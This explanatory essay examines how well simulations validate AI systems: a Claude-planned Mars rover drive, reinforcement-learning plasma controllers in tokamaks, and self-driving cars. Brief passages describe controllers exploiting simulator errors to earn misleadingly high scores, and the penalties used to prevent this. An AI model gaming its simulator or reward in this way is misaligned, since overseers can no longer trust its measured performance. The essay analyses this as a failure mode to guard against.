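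Even this test might have missed the fault in 2016. The simulated IMU would have saturated, but its flag would have lasted only 15 milliseconds, so the simulated lander would probably have recovered. The engineers needed to simulate both violent parachute motion and the true duration of the flag to see the crash in advance.

The board similarly said of the real landing that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely, and nobody would have found the other weaknesses. The landing would then have appeared to confirm a faulty parachute model, on which ESA planned to base the model for its next mission.

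### A route written by a language model

The Perseverance rover has explored the area around Jezero Crater since February 2021. Human planners normally choose its route by studying images and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover instead followed waypoints from Claude, a language model that can also interpret images. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

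Claude received pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. It used these to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* that JPL's engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built a path out of ten-metre segments, then critiqued the path and revised its waypoints. It wrote the commands for the drive in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for earlier Mars rovers.

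The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a simulation of this particular rover. A digital twin is supposed to stay matched to its machine, whereas Schiaparelli's engineers had not kept their models matched to the lander's actual balance and asymmetries. The check covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are values a spacecraft reports about its own state, such as the angle of a joint or the temperature of a motor. This number describes how closely the team examined a simulated drive, not how many drives they simulated or how often those drives failed.

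JPL says the check ensured that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Commands went to Mars only after this step, so a mistake that appeared in the twin would only have taken time to fix.

The engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the images from orbit, so the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. JPL described the AI as using the same images and data as human planners and creating the route without their input. Both descriptions need qualifying, because the route sent to the rover included these human corrections.

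Perseverance still had to choose a path between the waypoints. Its navigation system, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of camera images, identifies rocks and steep patches, and selects a safe path while the rover keeps moving. AutoNav works from the rover's viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead, so the rover also needs waypoints. If a waypoint had led the rover towards a boulder that was invisible from orbit, AutoNav might have steered around the boulder.

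The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. These drives were substantial but not exceptional, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that Perseverance had covered 411.7 metres in one day that June. An image NASA published of the second drive shows the rover's actual track closely following the planned one.

### What the digital twin could not know

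A digital twin can show whether the rover's software will accept a sequence of commands, where the rover should end up if the wheels grip as expected, and whether the planned path crosses a mapped slope or rock. These checks are useful because a badly formed command could waste a day or endanger the rover. But the twin contains only what engineers have measured or assumed about Mars. It cannot reveal a rock too small to appear in orbital images, or how firm the sand is where the rover has never been.

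In 2009, NASA's rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. Checking commands more thoroughly does not prevent this kind of failure, because the wheels can sink even when every command is valid and the rover's software executes it correctly. A simulation that assumed firm soil would have shown Spirit continuing to drive.

AutoNav has a similar weakness, because it judges terrain mainly by its shape. Chiu and colleagues point out that ground can look passable in a three-dimensional map and still make the wheels slip. They measure slip by comparing two estimates of the rover's position, one from the turning of its wheels and one from its camera images:

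slip = distance between the two position estimates ÷ distance travelled according to the wheels.

If the wheels turn far enough to move the rover one metre forward but the cameras show that it moved only 40 centimetres, the slip is 0.6. At a slip of 1, the wheels turn but the rover doesn't move.

The researchers, some of whom work at JPL, used this measure to train a system that predicts slip from images. They had records from about 500 Martian days and 45 kilometres of driving, but serious slip was rare in them because planners and AutoNav try to avoid ground where the rover might slip. Collecting more examples would mean sending the rover onto dangerous ground.

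They solved this by training the system first to rank places by how much the rover slipped there, and then to estimate a range of likely slip for each place. The system's danger score for a place is either the middle estimate or the width of the range, whichever is larger. For example, if the middle estimate is 0.1 but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.7, the danger score is 0.65. Unfamiliar ground therefore counts as dangerous even if the middle estimate suggests it is safe.

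On Martian data held back from training, the system rated a randomly chosen piece of bad ground as worse than a randomly chosen piece of good ground 87.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. That could help a planner choose between two routes, but it leaves many errors for a vehicle that nobody can rescue. The researchers also combined the system with the rover's path-planning software on a test vehicle on Earth, but they have not reported using it on Mars.

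### How much two drives prove

Two successful drives give almost no information about how often Claude's routes would fail. They rule out only failure rates above about 78%, with 95% confidence, using the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. A planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of completing both drives.

Perseverance's ordinary driving has a much longer record. The rover was still moving in October 2026, when CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* put its total distance at 28.1 miles (about 45 kilometres). Chiu and colleagues' data cover roughly 500 driving days without a permanent entrapment. If those days were independent trials, that record would put the risk below about 0.6% per driving day. Even then, the figure would apply only to the kind of terrain the planners chose. The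 team would need hundreds of drives with the same planning model to support a similar claim for AI-planned routes.

The two drives also tested the engineers' corrections to Claude's route and AutoNav, which could avoid some of the remaining hazards. This combination worked both times, which is what matters for the mission. But the drives don't show what would have happened without the corrections, so they are poor evidence for removing human review. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve route-planning time, but part of that saving could disappear if every plan still needed a careful check against the rover's own pictures.

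JPL could learn more without risking the rover by running Claude in shadow mode. Claude would plan a route every driving day, but the human planners would send the rover their own route, and the engineers would record every place where they would have corrected Claude's. A few hundred such days would show how often Claude misses hazards that people notice. They would not show what happens on ground that only Claude would have chosen, or which hazards both Claude and the planners miss, such as soft soil that looks firm.

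AI-planned driving had not become routine by the autumn of 2026. In August, Brown still described the December drives as two demonstrations. In October, Vandi Verma, chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that the team was still exploring generative AI for planning routes.

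## Plasma control in fusion reactors

Fusion researchers, unlike Schiaparelli's engineers, can practise on small machines before they risk large ones. The most studied fusion machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Above 100 million degrees Celsius, hydrogen nuclei in the plasma can fuse and release energy. Coils around the vessel produce part of the magnetic field, and an electric current through the plasma produces the rest. In each run, or shot, the operators raise this current, hold it steady and then lower it.

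A plasma with a tall cross-section holds its heat better than a round one, but it tends to drift up or down at an accelerating rate. A control system has to keep adjusting the magnetic coils to push it back.

### Why a large machine cannot afford disruptions

In a disruption, the plasma loses confinement within milliseconds, and its heat and magnetic energy go into the walls. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey that found disruptions in 3–4% of routine shots at JET, a large European tokamak.

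A small machine can survive a disruption because its plasma holds little energy. The magnetic energy of a current I is ½LI², where the inductance L grows with the size of the ring. TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, ran at about 150,000 amperes in many of the experiments below. ARC, a power plant planned by the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, would run at about 10 million amperes. Its current would be about 67 times TCV's, so its magnetic energy would be about 4,400 times as great, even before allowing for its larger size. According to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France.

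Large machines also face a danger from runaway electrons, which barely matter in small ones. When the current collapses, the changing magnetic field can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. These knock other electrons up to speed, and the resulting avalanche can form a beam that damages the wall. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (2025) states that this multiplication could be more than 100 times stronger in ARC than in SPARC, the smaller test machine the company is building first, although researchers had yet to evaluate this for ARC.

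### From a simulator to TCV without further training

The founding experiment in this field came from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which operates the TCV tokamak. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network entirely in simulation, then ran it on TCV without adjusting it. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The network read about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It replaced a set of separate controllers that engineers have to redesign whenever they want a new plasma shape.

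The simulator treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits that induce currents in each other and in the plasma. It assumes that the plasma is the same all the way round the ring and always in balance, so that the magnetic force cancels the outward push of the pressure:

J × B = ∇p,

where J is the current density, B the magnetic field and ∇p the change in pressure from place to place. The simulator does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple curves and leaves their exact form open. These omissions keep the simulator fast enough for training, which still took one to three days with 5,000 copies running in parallel.

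The researchers used domain randomisation to account for the unknowns. At the start of each simulated run, they drew new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current was concentrated at the centre, within ranges taken from earlier TCV experiments. The network never received these values, because nobody can measure them directly on TCV. The simulator also included sensor delays and noise, and power supply errors.

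The researchers also knew that the simulator represented some conditions poorly, so they ended any run that entered those conditions and gave the network a large penalty. They call this learned-region avoidance. It discourages the network from exploiting the simulator's mistakes, which is how Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller earned misleadingly high scores.

The researchers used the same technique to deal with a hardware fault. TCV's power supply could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction and the controller commanded too little voltage. They penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to apply more voltage when reversing a coil's current.

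Training a network to avoid regions where the simulator is unreliable has two weaknesses. First, somebody must already know where those regions are, and Schiaparelli's team did not know this about their parachute model. Second, each simulated run stops at the boundary, so the network gets no training in recovering after the plasma crosses it. If an unexpected disturbance pushes a real plasma across, the network's response will be untested.

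Before engineers loaded the compiled network into TCV's control system, they checked that every version finished its calculation within the 50 microseconds available. In each shot, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady, then handed control to the network at a preset time (0.0872 seconds in the basic test). The network therefore took over in a state close to the one it had started from in training, which the researchers had reconstructed from an earlier shot.

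Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in the current and 2 centimetres in the shape reasonable. All five of these experiments met both limits, measured as root-mean-square errors:

| Experiment on TCV | Error in current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes in current, shape and position | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for ITER | 2.6 | 1.4 |
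| D-shaped plasma with the D reversed | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The very tall plasma was the hardest to stabilise. A small vertical displacement would have grown about 2.7-fold in 0.7 milliseconds, leaving the network only seven control steps to stop it. The heated plasma was a better test of the simulator, because heating changes the plasma in ways the simulator does not calculate. The network still kept control, helped by randomised training and constant feedback.

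The shape errors are estimates because nobody can observe the plasma's edge directly. The method that reconstructs it from magnetic measurements is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre. The results also measure accuracy in selected experiments, not how often the controller fails. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a simpler backup controller or an interlock for any machine that cannot tolerate a disruption.

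Some quantities also settled slightly away from their targets. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues changed the network and its training to reduce such errors, and tested the new controllers on TCV.

### A simulator learned from past shots

A plasma held in the right shape can still become unstable inside. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect into separate islands, and the plasma loses energy. Seo and colleagues call this the leading cause of disruptions. Calculating it from physics is too slow to do during a shot, so they trained a neural network on past shots at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The network uses the plasma's state and the planned control actions to predict, 25 milliseconds ahead, the plasma's normalised pressure and its "tearability", a score between 0 and 1 for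 the likelihood of tearing.

This model then served as the simulator for training a controller, which could change the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. With β for the predicted pressure, T for the tearability and k for a chosen threshold, the reward was

β if T < k, and k − T otherwise.

The controller therefore earned more for higher pressure, but only while the predicted risk stayed below the threshold.

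The researchers tested three thresholds under conditions similar to those planned for ITER. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted to the planned end of the steady phase. The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, kept the tearability very low for five seconds, and then a large instability ended the shot. The model had predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason. The error was in the simulated controls rather than the simulated plasma, because the training had not included this limit. A cautious controller reaches the limit more often than a less cautious one.

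All but one of the session's earlier shots disrupted, compared with two after AI control began. This comparison is somewhat biased in the controller's favour, because the earlier group includes shots in which tearing started before the controller took over. One of the two later disruptions followed an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current.

Some of the other evidence depends on the model used to train the controller. The researchers report that the controller reduced tearability in 98.6% of unstable cases drawn from past data, but the same model predicted these responses. If the model is wrong about some kind of plasma, both the controller and its score will be wrong there. The real shots avoid this problem because the plasma's survival in them does not depend on the model.

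### Predictions fixed before the shot

Operators can limit the damage from a failing plasma by shutting it down, but lowering the current can itself cause a disruption. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned simulator to plan safer shutdowns. The model combines physical equations with neural networks, and in places it limits how far the networks can change the result. For example, a network can adjust the plasma's estimated heat-retention time by at most 25%. This structure let the model learn from only 311 shots, five of which were in the demanding high-pressure range.

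Reinforcement learning in this simulator produced a plan for each shutdown, which engineers entered into TCV's ordinary control system. The AI was therefore not in control during the shot, and people could inspect the whole plan beforehand.

The researchers ran nine shots and retrained the model on new data along the way. One early shot disrupted because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. The plan would have been stable with perfect control, but this small error made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster. The researchers learned from this one disruption, which the machine could tolerate, that their training had omitted such errors. They then added random gap errors to the training, and a later shot with similar errors remained stable.

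On the last day, they raised the current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes. No shutdown of this type of plasma had ever been recorded at the higher current, and they generated their predictions before the two shots. In one, the stored energy and density closely followed the predictions, although the shape was harder to control than expected. In the other, a heating beam failed and a tearing instability appeared. The plasma moved further from its predicted course but still shut down safely.

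Researchers call this a predict-first experiment. It is stronger evidence than an equally close fit made afterwards, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match results that are already known even if it is wrong. Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit:

new odds that the model is sound = old odds × (probability of a match if it is sound ÷ probability of a match if it is not).

Suppose that, after adjustment, a sound model matches the data 99% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1.1. If both models must predict the data in advance, and the sound one matches 80% of the time and the unsound one 10%, a match multiplies those odds by 8. Fixing the prediction in advance also stops researchers from choosing afterwards which shots to exclude or which quantities to report. The same safeguard applies to forecasts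 of a language model's behaviour.

The predicted range must also be narrow enough to be proved wrong, since almost any outcome would fall within a very wide one. Wang and colleagues published ranges for several quantities, and some measurements fell outside them. They also state that they did not predict their temperature and density profiles in advance.

The last five shutdowns Wang and colleagues ran all succeeded, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 45%. Even this bound assumes the five were repeats of one test, but the plans changed between them.

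### Simulating SPARC before its first plasma

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, to prepare SPARC. TORAX calculates how heat, particles and current spread through the plasma (*EurekaBench*, 2026), so it covers much of what the simulator for the 2022 experiment left out. The two companies announced a partnership in October 2025. According to *Google DeepMind Partners With Energy Startup to Accelerate Fusion Power* (Tomorrow's World Today), TORAX allows millions of virtual experiments before SPARC is switched on, and AI agents can search these for efficient and robust ways to run it.

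Only tests on the real machine can show whether such a search has exploited the simulator's errors. At the time of the announcement, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that SPARC was expected to be fully turned on in late 2026 or early 2027. In July 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems was still assembling the tokamak. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that the company's chief executive put SPARC at about 80% complete and gave no new date. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) also announced a digital twin of SPARC, with Nvidia and Siemens. Engineers can match the twin to the machine's parts, but they cannot match it to SPARC's plasma until the machine produces one.

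Other simulation work from 2026 shows how much a controller's success can vary within its intended range. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev et al., 2026) describes a controller trained to start up plasmas in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. In 1,024 test cases, it reached the intended plasma configuration in 86% and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, it held the configuration to the end in only 28%. The researchers believe that many of the failed targets are impossible without extra heating. Every run began from the same plasma, so the test did not measure how sensitive the controller is to different starting conditions.

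### From a forgiving machine to an unforgiving one

The magnetic equations that apply to TCV should also apply to a reactor. Degrave and colleagues point out that every present-day tokamak obeys them, and see no reason to expect otherwise in future ones. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, which has almost twice TCV's radius. But a network built for TCV's 19 coils cannot run another tokamak. Engineers would have to describe the new machine in the simulator and train a new controller, so the results on TCV support the training method rather than any particular reactor controller.

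The method also relied on past TCV shots for the randomisation ranges and the starting state for training, and a new reactor has none. Degrave and colleagues expect the design process to supply most of this information. That seems reasonable for coil positions, but less so for the behaviour of a plasma that nobody has produced. In a reactor, fusion will also supply much of the plasma's heat, so reducing the beam power will have less effect than it does at DIII-D. Seo and colleagues expect ITER and later reactors to have different sensors and controls, and say that controllers that work with more limited equipment still need to be developed.

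Small machines provide the least evidence about the consequences of failure. Reactor designers plan to soften disruptions by injecting large amounts of material to radiate the heat away. *Effect of scrape-off losses and current flattening on runaway electron dynamics* (2026) notes that existing machines cannot fully reproduce the physics that matters at reactor scale. Earlier modelling of ARC had predicted beams of runaway electrons carrying more than a million amperes. In the paper's simulations, the loss of electrons at the plasma's edge reduced these beams only modestly. Adding the flattening of the current across the plasma widened the range of conditions in which the injected material might keep the beams manageable. The predicted damage therefore depends on which effects the model includes.

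Operators can still limit the damage from real trials by starting at low power. Wang and colleagues expect both SPARC and ITER to begin at low performance and increase it gradually. At a quarter of the full current, a given plasma has about a sixteenth of the magnetic energy, so an early disruption does far less harm. Each level also supplies data for the next. Engineers could record a prediction before each shot and raise the current only if the result fell within the predicted range. SPARC would similarly supply data for ARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says will reduce the remaining uncertainties in ARC's physics.

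This approach assumes that a small step up in power brings only a small change in behaviour, which may not be true. In a high-performance campaign at JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%, according to Wang and colleagues. That step was proportionally slightly smaller than the one Wang and colleagues made successfully at TCV. A reactor therefore needs the backup controller and interlock that Degrave and colleagues recommend, even after a long series of correct predictions. Operators can rehearse an emergency shutdown at low current, but fully testing how well it limits damage would require a disruption at full current.

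## Self-driving cars

Developers can use real-world trial and error far more freely with a self-driving car than with a full-size fusion reactor. Most trips are uneventful, and a trained person behind the wheel can take over when the software makes a mistake. But human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that developers would need an enormous number of test miles to show that a self-driving car is no deadlier than they are.

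### The miles needed to prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that number. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109 for a car exactly as deadly as human drivers. The reasoning behind the rule of three, which treats the miles as independent of each other, gives the number of miles without a death that developers need to show with confidence C that their car is no deadlier:

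n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln R.

At 95% confidence, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Even this assumes that nobody dies, and it shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate and λ the fleet's lower rate. The distance required is

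n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 limits the chance of missing a real improvement to 20%. If the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need 518 years to drive. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they happen more often. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash.

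The argument predates self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) points to two similar aerospace analyses from almost 25 years earlier. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote one of them, defended the RAND calculation in the same discussion. Jones (2025) quotes him as saying that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

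Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. They recommended simulation among other methods but warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars have since covered about as many miles as RAND's simplest case requires. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates a total of roughly 300 million miles for all operators by December 2025, extrapolating from Waymo's market share.

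Waymo's cars have still not driven far enough to show much about how often they cause deaths. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death about 20% of the time, and a fleet half as deadly about 56% of the time. A low count would therefore be only weak evidence that the cars are safer.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles.

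These comparisons depend on how Waymo calculates the human rates. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes.

A more important limit is that the figures cover only certain roads. Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also don't show how safe other companies' cars are, since researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage.

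Waymo collected all this evidence after putting the cars on the road, and it calls the data retrospective. It says its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment. That review has to rely on other evidence, much of it from simulation.

### From replayed drives to public roads

The simplest simulated test replays a recorded drive. The software receives the recorded camera images and positions of other road users, and engineers compare its decisions with what the original driver did. This method is cheap and uses real situations, but the recorded traffic cannot react. If the tested software brakes for a cyclist whom the original driver passed, the recorded car behind continues at its old speed and drives through the simulated car, so the test shows a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Replay can also make unsafe driving look safe, which is more dangerous.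 If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, she will slow down in every replay, even when the tested software merges so badly that a real driver wouldn't have noticed in time.

Developers can replace the recorded traffic with simulated drivers that react to the tested car. One widely used rule, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how quickly that gap is closing. A simulated driver behind the tested car therefore brakes when it does. But a driver that follows this rule always pays attention. Many real crashes involve somebody who is drunk, distracted or speeding, so developers have to add such behaviour deliberately.

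Reactive traffic can change the results considerably. *Sim2Val* compared fixed and reactive traffic on nuPlan, a public driving dataset, by measuring how often the tested car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The two sets of results had a correlation of only about 0.43, so the fixed-traffic results accounted for less than a fifth (0.43² ≈ 0.18) of the variation in the more realistic reactive-traffic results.

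In both kinds of test, the car itself is simulated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine real equipment with a simulation. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical component such as the car's computer receives simulated sensor data and sends steering and braking commands back to the simulation. This can reveal delays and overloads that would not appear on an engineer's desktop computer. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives through an empty space while its software receives data from a virtual street. Because the vehicle physically moves, it could injure people standing nearby.

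On a test track, the sensor data are real too. Engineers can stage a dangerous situation with a dummy pedestrian or a professional driver and repeat it, but each repetition takes time and track space. The final stage before driverless operation is driving on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. If the operator takes over, engineers can later simulate what the car would have done otherwise. The operator is the main protection for other road users at this stage, but can protect them only by noticing the car's mistakes in time.

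### Crashes replayed with a different driver

Simulation also lets developers test their software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo (2023) lists as part of its safety evidence a study its researchers published in 2021, which used 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, then reran the crashes in simulation with Waymo's software replacing a human driver. For crashes between two vehicles, they could run one simulation with the software replacing the driver who started the conflict and another with it replacing the driver who had to respond.

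This produced 91 simulations. In the 52 where the software replaced the driver who caused the conflict, it avoided every crash. In the 39 where it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 crashes and made 4 less severe. In the remaining 3, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, and the software made no difference.

The perfect score is less informative than it looks, because fatal crashes often begin with a driver who speeds or runs a red light, and software that obeys traffic law can avoid causing these crashes without any difficult driving. The responding role is a harder test because the software has to cope with somebody else's mistake.

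Waymo's later record on the road is partly consistent with the simulation. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. Careful driving can do little to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind. The comparison is loose because the road figures cover injuries of every severity and include crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead.

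Reconstructed human crashes also can't reveal a mistake that only a computer would make, because they contain only mistakes that people made.

Waymo's newer tools let engineers test situations that nobody has recorded. In February 2026 the company announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and matching data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, rearranging the road users or steering the car somewhere the original driver did not go. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

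Such scenes, like generated videos of robots, are better for finding failures than for showing that a car is safe. Waymo has little data on how drivers behave near a tornado, so the model must infer their behaviour from other situations.

### When simulated and physical tests disagree

A simulator can miss a failure that occurs in reality, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call false confidence, or show a failure that does not occur in reality, which they call a false alarm. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both by running matching tests on a small physical car, driven on indoor tracks a few metres across, and on its digital twin.

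Researchers tested two kinds of driving software. One was a neural network, trained on real camera images, that turned each image directly into driving commands. The other used lidar to detect obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it. Each had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections, and both systems completed every run in every form of test. On the harder course, one obstacle stood in a curve and the other just after it. A third course was in an unfamiliar room.

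Besides pure simulation and real driving, the researchers tried two combinations. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but its software received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software received camera images or lidar data from the real room with virtual objects inserted. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

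| Software and course | Real driving | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, engineers relying on the simulator would have rejected the camera system for failures that never occurred on the real car, and approved the lidar system, which failed half the time in reality. In the unfamiliar room, none of the camera system's real failures appeared in simulation.

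The researchers traced the lidar system's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, which showed that the failures came from obstacle detection. The simulated lidar had made detection too easy. Bypassing detection also reduced the typical distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

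The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled about 30% too far. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only about 14% too small on right turns. The researchers suspect that the digital twin was calibrated on right turns. Using the real car in vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed nearly all of these errors, but the camera system still failed every such test on the harder course, so realistic images mattered more for this system than realistic motion.

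These are small samples. If the lidar system were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation, all four failures would have happened in the real runs about 4% of the time. The car was also a scale model, and the researchers say their simulator's unrealistic graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and better simulators, but to a different degree.

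Comparing simulations with full-size cars is harder. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) describes a three-year project that paired simulations with track tests of a Volvo XC90. Sensors failed and left gaps in the data, and the simulated and physical measurements used different time steps. One participant said there were too few runs of each scenario to draw statistically significant conclusions. Accurate sensor models were also scarce, partly because suppliers do not want to reveal the limitations of their sensors.

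Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that its simulated images look more realistic doesn't establish whether the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as in reality.

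### Correcting many simulated drives with a few real ones

An imperfect simulator can still be useful if its results rise and fall with the real ones. *Sim2Val* uses a statistical technique called control variates to exploit this. Suppose engineers want to know how close a car comes to other vehicles on an average drive. They run n paired tests, each giving a real distance and a simulated one, and a further k tests in simulation only. They then calculate

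estimate = average real result − β × (average simulated result in the paired tests − average simulated result in the extra tests).

The bracket shows whether the paired tests happened to be unusual. If the simulated car kept a greater distance in them than in the extra tests, the paired tests were probably easier than average, so the formula lowers the real average by an amount that depends on β. A simulator that makes every distance two metres too long does not affect the estimate, because this error cancels out in the bracket.

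With the best choice of β, and with ρ for the correlation between the real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the real results ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)).

With unlimited simulation, k ÷ (k + n) approaches 1, and the last factor approaches 1 − ρ². For a correlation of 0.9, this limit is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so 100 paired tests are as precise as 100 ÷ 0.19, or about 526, real drives alone. With only 1,000 extra simulated drives, the 100 paired tests are as precise as about 379 real drives.

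The benefit falls quickly as the correlation weakens. At a correlation of 0.43, the value for near-collisions with replayed traffic, 100 paired tests give an estimate at most as precise as 123 real tests would without simulation. In *Sim2Val*'s test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations made almost no difference. The researchers then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command the robot received, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the paired tests used to train this model could not also be used for the estimate.

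Results were much better for a real car. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, reconstructed 138 recorded drives through intersections in a simulator that can generate new camera views when the car leaves its original path. The simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining the 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given.

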